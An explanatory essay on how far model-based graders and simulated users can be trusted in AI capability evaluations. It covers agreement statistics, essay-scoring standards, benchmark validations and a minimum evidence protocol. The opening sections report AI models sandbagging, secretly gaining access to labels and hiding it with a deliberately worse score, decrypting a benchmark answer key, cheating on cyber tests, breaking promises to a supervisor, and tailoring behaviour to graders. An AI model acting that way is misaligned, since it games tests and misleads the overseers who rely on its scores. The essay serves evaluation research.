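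There is less evidence that models withhold effort, which is often called sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises an AISI report that found models can underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats spontaneous underperformance as possible, for instance by a model trying to improve its chances of deployment.

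*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It lowered its score to hide how it had got the answers, rather than to hide what it could do.

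A model that recognises an evaluation can also find the answers instead of working them out. Claude Opus 4.6 identified BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-search questions, while taking it and decrypted the answer key (OECD, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key*, 2026). The effect on the score seems to have been small. Anthropic later found 11 problems in one set of results that the model had solved in unintended ways, and reran them with the leaked answers blocked. The model still answered eight correctly, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

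AISI found that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of cybersecurity test runs, and its monitor may have missed some cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A grader that sees only the final answer would give credit whenever cheating produced the right one. These rates don't measure evaluation awareness, though, because a model might take the same shortcuts in real work.

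### When answers adapt to the grader

People adapted to automated graders long before language models did. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited writing experts to fool e-rater, an essay-scoring program from the Educational Testing Service. The experts knew how the program worked and tried to get scores higher or lower than their essays deserved. Compared with two trained human readers, e-rater was easier to fool into giving scores that were too high.

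*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program whose incoherent essays received high marks from several essay-scoring systems. ETS researchers then developed a way to flag these essays. The article objects that this solves a problem that doesn't exist, because the generator was a research tool that no student could use in an exam. The underlying weakness is that the scoring systems measure features that usually accompany good writing, and a writer can include those features without writing well.

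A developer can weaken the link between score and quality without trying to fool anyone, just by using a grader to choose among versions of a model. Suppose the versions' true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the grader's errors differ between versions with a standard deviation of 4 points. If both are roughly normal and unrelated to each other, the share of a version's apparent advantage that is real is on average equal to the reliability ratio from classical test theory:

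$$\frac{9}{9+16}=0.36.$$

A version that scores 10 points above average is then only about 3.6 points better. The highest-scoring version probably ranks first partly because of errors in its favour.

Training on a grader's scores can do more damage because it changes the answers themselves. It rewards every answer the grader accepts, including the wrong ones, so the model may learn to make the kinds of mistake the grader misses. Suppose the grader in the running example comes to accept 60% of the model's wrong answers instead of 20%. A model that is right 60% of the time then scores 78% instead of 62%, although it is no more accurate.

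As well as learning one grader's weaknesses, a model might learn more generally to base its behaviour on what it believes a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call the degree to which a model does this "reward-seeking". It is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model behaves just as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what they want.

The researchers therefore created a conflict between what graders reward and what OpenAI's leadership wants. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which graders reward finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were reversed. They kept these claims out of the prompt because a capable model might have taken them for a test. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and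 could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing graders reward finishing | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even without any invented documents. Most of the effect therefore came from the model becoming much more honest when it believed that graders reward honesty. The late version also followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the early one did in harmless choices of coding style, although this trend was weak or uncertain in some tests. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They also measure how strongly the model responded to beliefs about graders, not the error in any capability score.

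*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines how models reason about grading and oversight. Such reasoning increased during o3's training, and OpenAI notes that this happened in capability evaluations as well as tests of conduct. These results suggest that a model can adapt to a grader it has never encountered by guessing what graders usually reward. A new or secret grader therefore protects against answers tailored to the old one, but less well against answers tailored to graders in general, particularly since graders from different companies share many errors.

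People can detect this kind of adaptation by checking the new model's answers, provided they can tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Developers also train models on human approval, so a model may have adapted to weaknesses in human judgement too. A quick human check could then agree with the grader because the same answers mislead both.

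## What evidence should accompany a capability result that rests on a grader or simulated user?

Official guidance on this question is recent and mostly concerns graders. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a network of ten governments' AI institutes completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It recommends that they check a grader's verdicts against human judgments on a representative sample, look for bias, keep the grader's logs, and record exact model versions.

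The Network recommends treating the choice to automate grading as a separate decision, because automation pushes evaluators towards measuring qualities that are easy for a machine to score. Evaluators should adjust prompts and other parts of a test using different data from the data they use to produce the final result. The same rule makes sense for graders. If a team rewrites a grader's prompt until the grader matches 100 human labels, its agreement with those labels will overstate its agreement with new ones.

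The Network's guidance does not set a minimum level of agreement or number of human labels, so an evaluator could compare 20 of the grader's verdicts with a colleague's, find middling agreement and still describe the grader as validated. The guidance also excludes tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results, and gives no comparable advice on simulated users. It recommends using the same grader for every tested model so that scores are comparable. This prevents differences in severity between graders from affecting the comparison, but one grader can still favour some models over others.

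The Network built on a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft calls for confidence intervals and for claims that stay within a benchmark's intended scope. It also cautions that automated benchmarks work less well for subjective tasks and tasks that involve people, which are the ones for which evaluators most often need graders and simulated users.

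A companion NIST report, AI 800-3, offers better ways to calculate margins of error. NIST illustrates them with 22 models on three benchmarks, all with answer keys. For a benchmark with a model-based grader, a margin calculated this way would leave out the grader's errors unless the evaluator estimated them separately.

The National Fair Housing Alliance used a grader to test whether models steer home buyers by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that people who read the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The letter also warns that a provider may withdraw the grading model, and asks for a plan to replace it. An evaluator who keeps a set of human-labelled answers can at least measure how the replacement differs.

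### A minimum protocol for graders

Norman and colleagues propose a more specific list, the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. Before relying on a grader, an evaluator should:

1. report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure;
2. show each pair of answers in both orders and report how far the first position's share of wins is from one half;
3. repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching switched off so that the provider can't simply return a stored verdict;
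4. use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers;
5. if the grader agrees with itself more than 95% of the time on their measure, confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

These checks take little effort because they use existing benchmarks, and they would identify the two graders that were highly repeatable but strongly biased towards one position. However, the protocol requires evaluators to report kappa but sets no minimum. Llama 3.3 70B had a position bias of only 0.057, well within the limit, but its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28.

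The protocol also tests the grader on someone else's questions, so it would not reveal whether the grader is too strict on the evaluator's own task or misses the newest model's mistakes. The second step applies only to pairwise graders. Norman and colleagues also suggest that validation no longer needs to emphasise length bias in standard pairwise comparisons, but another study found a clear preference for padded answers in two of the models it tested. A length check takes little effort, so it seems too early to drop it.

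### How essay scoring sets a pass mark

Examination boards have had to decide for much longer when a machine's marks are good enough. In 2012, David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer published the criteria that the Educational Testing Service used for automated essay scoring. The main numerical ones were:

| What the evaluator compares | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Machine and human marks | Weighted kappa and correlation of at least 0.70 |
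| Machine–human agreement and human–human agreement | The first no more than 0.10 below the second |
| Average machine mark and average human mark | A gap of at most 0.15 standard deviations |
| The same averages within each group of test takers | A gap of at most 0.10 standard deviations |

The weighted kappa here penalises large disagreements more than small ones, with a two-point gap counting four times as much as a one-point gap. At the 0.70 minimum, the machine's marks account for roughly half the variation in human marks, since $0.7^2 = 0.49$. The second criterion guards against a machine that scores above 0.70 on an easy task where two human markers would reach 0.90.

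The third detects severity, which a correlation cannot show. The fourth is needed because errors can cancel across groups. If a program marks one language group 0.2 standard deviations too high and an equally large group 0.2 too low, the overall averages still match.

In a capability evaluation, the tested models take the place of the groups of test takers. A grader that scores some models more generously than others can reverse their ranking. The essay criterion of 0.10 standard deviations would be too loose for close comparisons. When a model succeeds about 60% of the time, the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}\approx0.49$, so 0.10 standard deviations is 4.9 percentage points. A grader could meet the criterion and still overrate one model and underrate another by that much, which would create a gap of nearly 10 points between two equally good models.

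Besides agreement, Williamson and colleagues wanted evidence that machine marks relate to other measures of ability as human marks do, and that using them would not harm the decisions based on them. For the GRE, a graduate admissions test, the machine's mark was used only to check a human one, and a second person read the essay if the two differed too much. A grader too weak to replace people can still be useful for checking their marks.

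### What developers have checked

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations and uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether a model's replies meet criteria written by doctors. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with doctors' on 34 criteria that several doctors had agreed were important. In five of the seven themes, GPT-4.1 matched doctors' verdicts better than the average doctor did. But most of the roughly 48,000 criteria are specific to one conversation, and the comparison did not cover those. It also couldn't show whether following the advice would leave people better off.

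*PaperBench* (2025) asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, with rubrics that break the work into 8,316 separately marked requirements. Marking one attempt takes an expert tens of hours, so OpenAI had people mark partial reproductions of five papers and compared several graders' marks with theirs. The best grader, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of accepted items that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving items that were accepted, so it does not show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient. The five reproductions were written from scratch or adapted from the original authors' code, and an agent's attempt may fail in different ways, for example by looking complete when it does not run.

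Benchmarks from 2026 often check their graders against human scores, but some checks are more demanding than others. For *PAST-Bench* (2026), which tests personal agents, two of the researchers scored 48 pieces of work without seeing the grader's score, the model's name or each other's scores. Their scores were within 0.25 points of each other on 47 of the 48, but the grader's score was within 0.25 points of their average on only 33. The researchers therefore describe the grader as useful but no substitute for human judgment.

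The grader in that study, MiniMax-M2.7, also powered some of the tested agents. Forty-eight samples spread over several systems are too few to show whether it favoured those agents, and the researchers did not try a different grading model or prompt.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), a paper on a system that analyses brain scans, reports that a reviewer confirmed 261 of 272 randomly chosen grader verdicts. But the reviewer saw each recorded verdict before judging the item, which may have made agreement more likely. The random sample is a strength, and so is reporting the direction of the errors. The grader tended to be too strict, so the researchers could argue that they had not exaggerated their system's gains.

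*MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice flaws in the material they receive. To check its grading, three graduate annotators labelled 180 questions. The combined verdict of three model graders matched the human majority with a kappa of 0.77 on one part of the benchmark and 0.71 on another. Agreement among the annotators was 0.79 and 0.75, so the gap between grader and human agreement was well within what essay scoring would allow. The researchers instead justified the grader by noting that every kappa exceeded 0.61, a conventional threshold for "substantial" agreement. Landis and Koch, who proposed that threshold in 1977, called their divisions arbitrary, and the threshold is the same regardless of how the score will be used.

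Agreement between graders needs careful interpretation because they may make the same mistakes. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as graders. Each agreed with a human consensus on about 91% of cases. If their disagreements with that consensus were unrelated, they would agree with each other on at most about 84% of cases, but they agreed on 96% of the full set of responses. They therefore probably disagreed with the consensus on mostly the same cases, although the humans may have been wrong in some of them.

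*SciIntBench* also breaks agreement down by how the request is phrased. Agreement was lowest, both between graders and people and among the people, when the request hid its purpose. In an evaluation made up mostly of such requests, the grader would be less reliable than the overall agreement figure indicates. Opus 4.7 returned no valid verdict for 979 of the 21,600 responses, and if those were unusually hard or sensitive cases, leaving them out would also affect the score.

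Agreement figures for panels of graders also need to be broken down by criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, the majority verdict of three graders had a kappa of only 0.34 on its weakest criterion.

### One result, several claims

Suppose agent A advises novices by chat on a laboratory procedure, a harmless stand-in for more dangerous work. In each of 1,000 different tasks, it talks to a simulated novice, and a model-based grader decides whether the novice ends up with a workable plan. A succeeds in 62% of tasks, and a rival agent, B, succeeds in 54%. A's developer has promised stronger safeguards for any agent that helps novices reach a workable plan at least 70% of the time.

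| Claim | Evidence about the grader | Evidence about the simulated novice | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worth testing further | Someone has read a few dozen verdicts | Someone has read the same conversations | None, if the developer labels the result exploratory |
| A is better than B | Human labels for both agents, showing that its errors differ by much less than 8 points | Human conversations with both agents, or a study in which the simulator correctly ranked agents this close in quality | A margin of error for the lead |
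| Real novices would succeed with A about 62% of the time | Its error rates on A's conversations with people, or a direct check of the plans | About 200 conversations between A and real novices | Tasks that resemble the real ones |
| A is below the 70% threshold | The same, with special attention to workable plans that it rejects | The same, including persistent and resourceful novices | A serious attempt to get A's best performance, and evidence that A did not hold back |

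The ranking can take the most work to establish of the last three claims, even though it seems the most modest. If the grader is right about 86% of the conversations, people would have to label about 430 from each agent to measure the difference in its errors between the agents to within 5 points. Those labels would not test whether the simulated novice behaves like a real one. With real people, the evaluator would need about 600 conversations with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point lead.

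Estimating A's success rate takes fewer people because there is only one agent to test and the claim allows more error. With 200 independent conversations, the 95% margin of error is ±6.7 percentage points. The participants also have to resemble the people the claim is about. A study with graduate students would provide little evidence about novices who have never worked in a laboratory.

A claim that the true success rate is below the 70% threshold depends on how high that rate could plausibly be. If 62% of 200 real novices succeeded, the one-sided 95% upper limit would be just under 68%. With 100 novices, it would be almost exactly 70%, too close to the threshold to support the claim. Simulated users have often produced success rates that were too high, which would make a simulated 62% reassuring, but specially trained ones have produced rates that were too low.

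A strict grader could also cause a threshold test to miss a dangerous capability, even though strict grading made the gains reported in the brain-scan study more believable.

The reverse claim needs much less evidence. If A had scored 75% with simulated novices, the developer could reasonably add the safeguards immediately and validate the method later, as long as the safeguards impose only a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

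A success rate also doesn't show how much of the success is due to the agent. Some novices would succeed with a search engine, so a claim that the agent increases the risk needs a control group without it. The Network treats these human uplift studies as a separate kind of evaluation. NIST opened a draft on them for comment in November 2026, titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

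### When a human check is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a decision based on the unchecked score would be wrong, $d$ the chance that a human check would reveal this in time, $L$ the loss from the wrong decision and $C$ the cost of the check. Ignoring false alarms, the check pays for itself if

$$p\,d\,L > C.$$

Suppose a check using 200 human conversations costs 5,000 dollars and would reveal 80% of wrong decisions, and deploying an unsuitable support agent would cost a company 100,000 dollars. The check is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong decision is above $5{,}000/(0.8\times100{,}000)$, or about 6%. Given how far success rates with simulated users have differed from those with humans, few companies could be confident that the chance is lower. But if a developer is choosing which of two prompts to try next, and a wrong choice would waste 1,000 dollars of work, the check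 would cost more than it could save.

For a threshold that concerns serious harm to the public, the loss $L$ is so large that even a small chance of error justifies an expensive study. That loss falls mostly on people other than the developer who pays for the study, so regulators or customers have a reason to require the evidence instead of leaving the calculation to the developer.

Evaluators can also get more from a fixed budget by choosing which cases people score. Jane Paik Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that the grader score every case and people score a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of case where the grader predicts human ratings poorly. Suppose 80% of conversations are simple ones, in which the grader's verdicts correlate at 0.9 with people's, and 20% are disputes, in which the correlation is 0.4. If about half the conversations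 of each kind succeed, the best use of 200 human labels is to assign about 69 to disputes instead of the 40 that a proportional sample would contain. This makes the 200 labels as useful as about 226 spread proportionally, which is a modest gain. Kim's method also helps evaluators calculate how many human and model ratings a study needs, so they can check whether their budget is large enough before they start.

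### The case for unvalidated methods

Unvalidated graders and simulated users are most defensible when someone can confirm the results. In the Yusuf Rossi conversation, GPT-4o made an exchange prematurely, which broke the store's policy even if the simulated customer was unrealistic. A developer could confirm this by reading the transcript. One genuine example is enough to show that such a mistake is possible, but estimating how often it happens with real customers requires evidence about real customers.

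Simulated conversations are cheap enough to run in numbers that no human study could match, so developers can use them to search for rare failures. If every use of a grader or simulated user required a human study first, developers would probably run fewer tests and concentrate on abilities that can be tested with an answer key.

An exploratory number may later appear in an announcement as if it were a finding. *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence, sensibly treats the score from its single model-based grader as supplementary. It also includes a program that regrades the saved results with other models, so readers can test whether a finding depends on the grader.

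Exploration can also increase the need for later validation, because the highest-scoring of many versions probably leads partly because of errors in its favour. Any public claim should therefore rest on human labels collected for the winning version after it was chosen.
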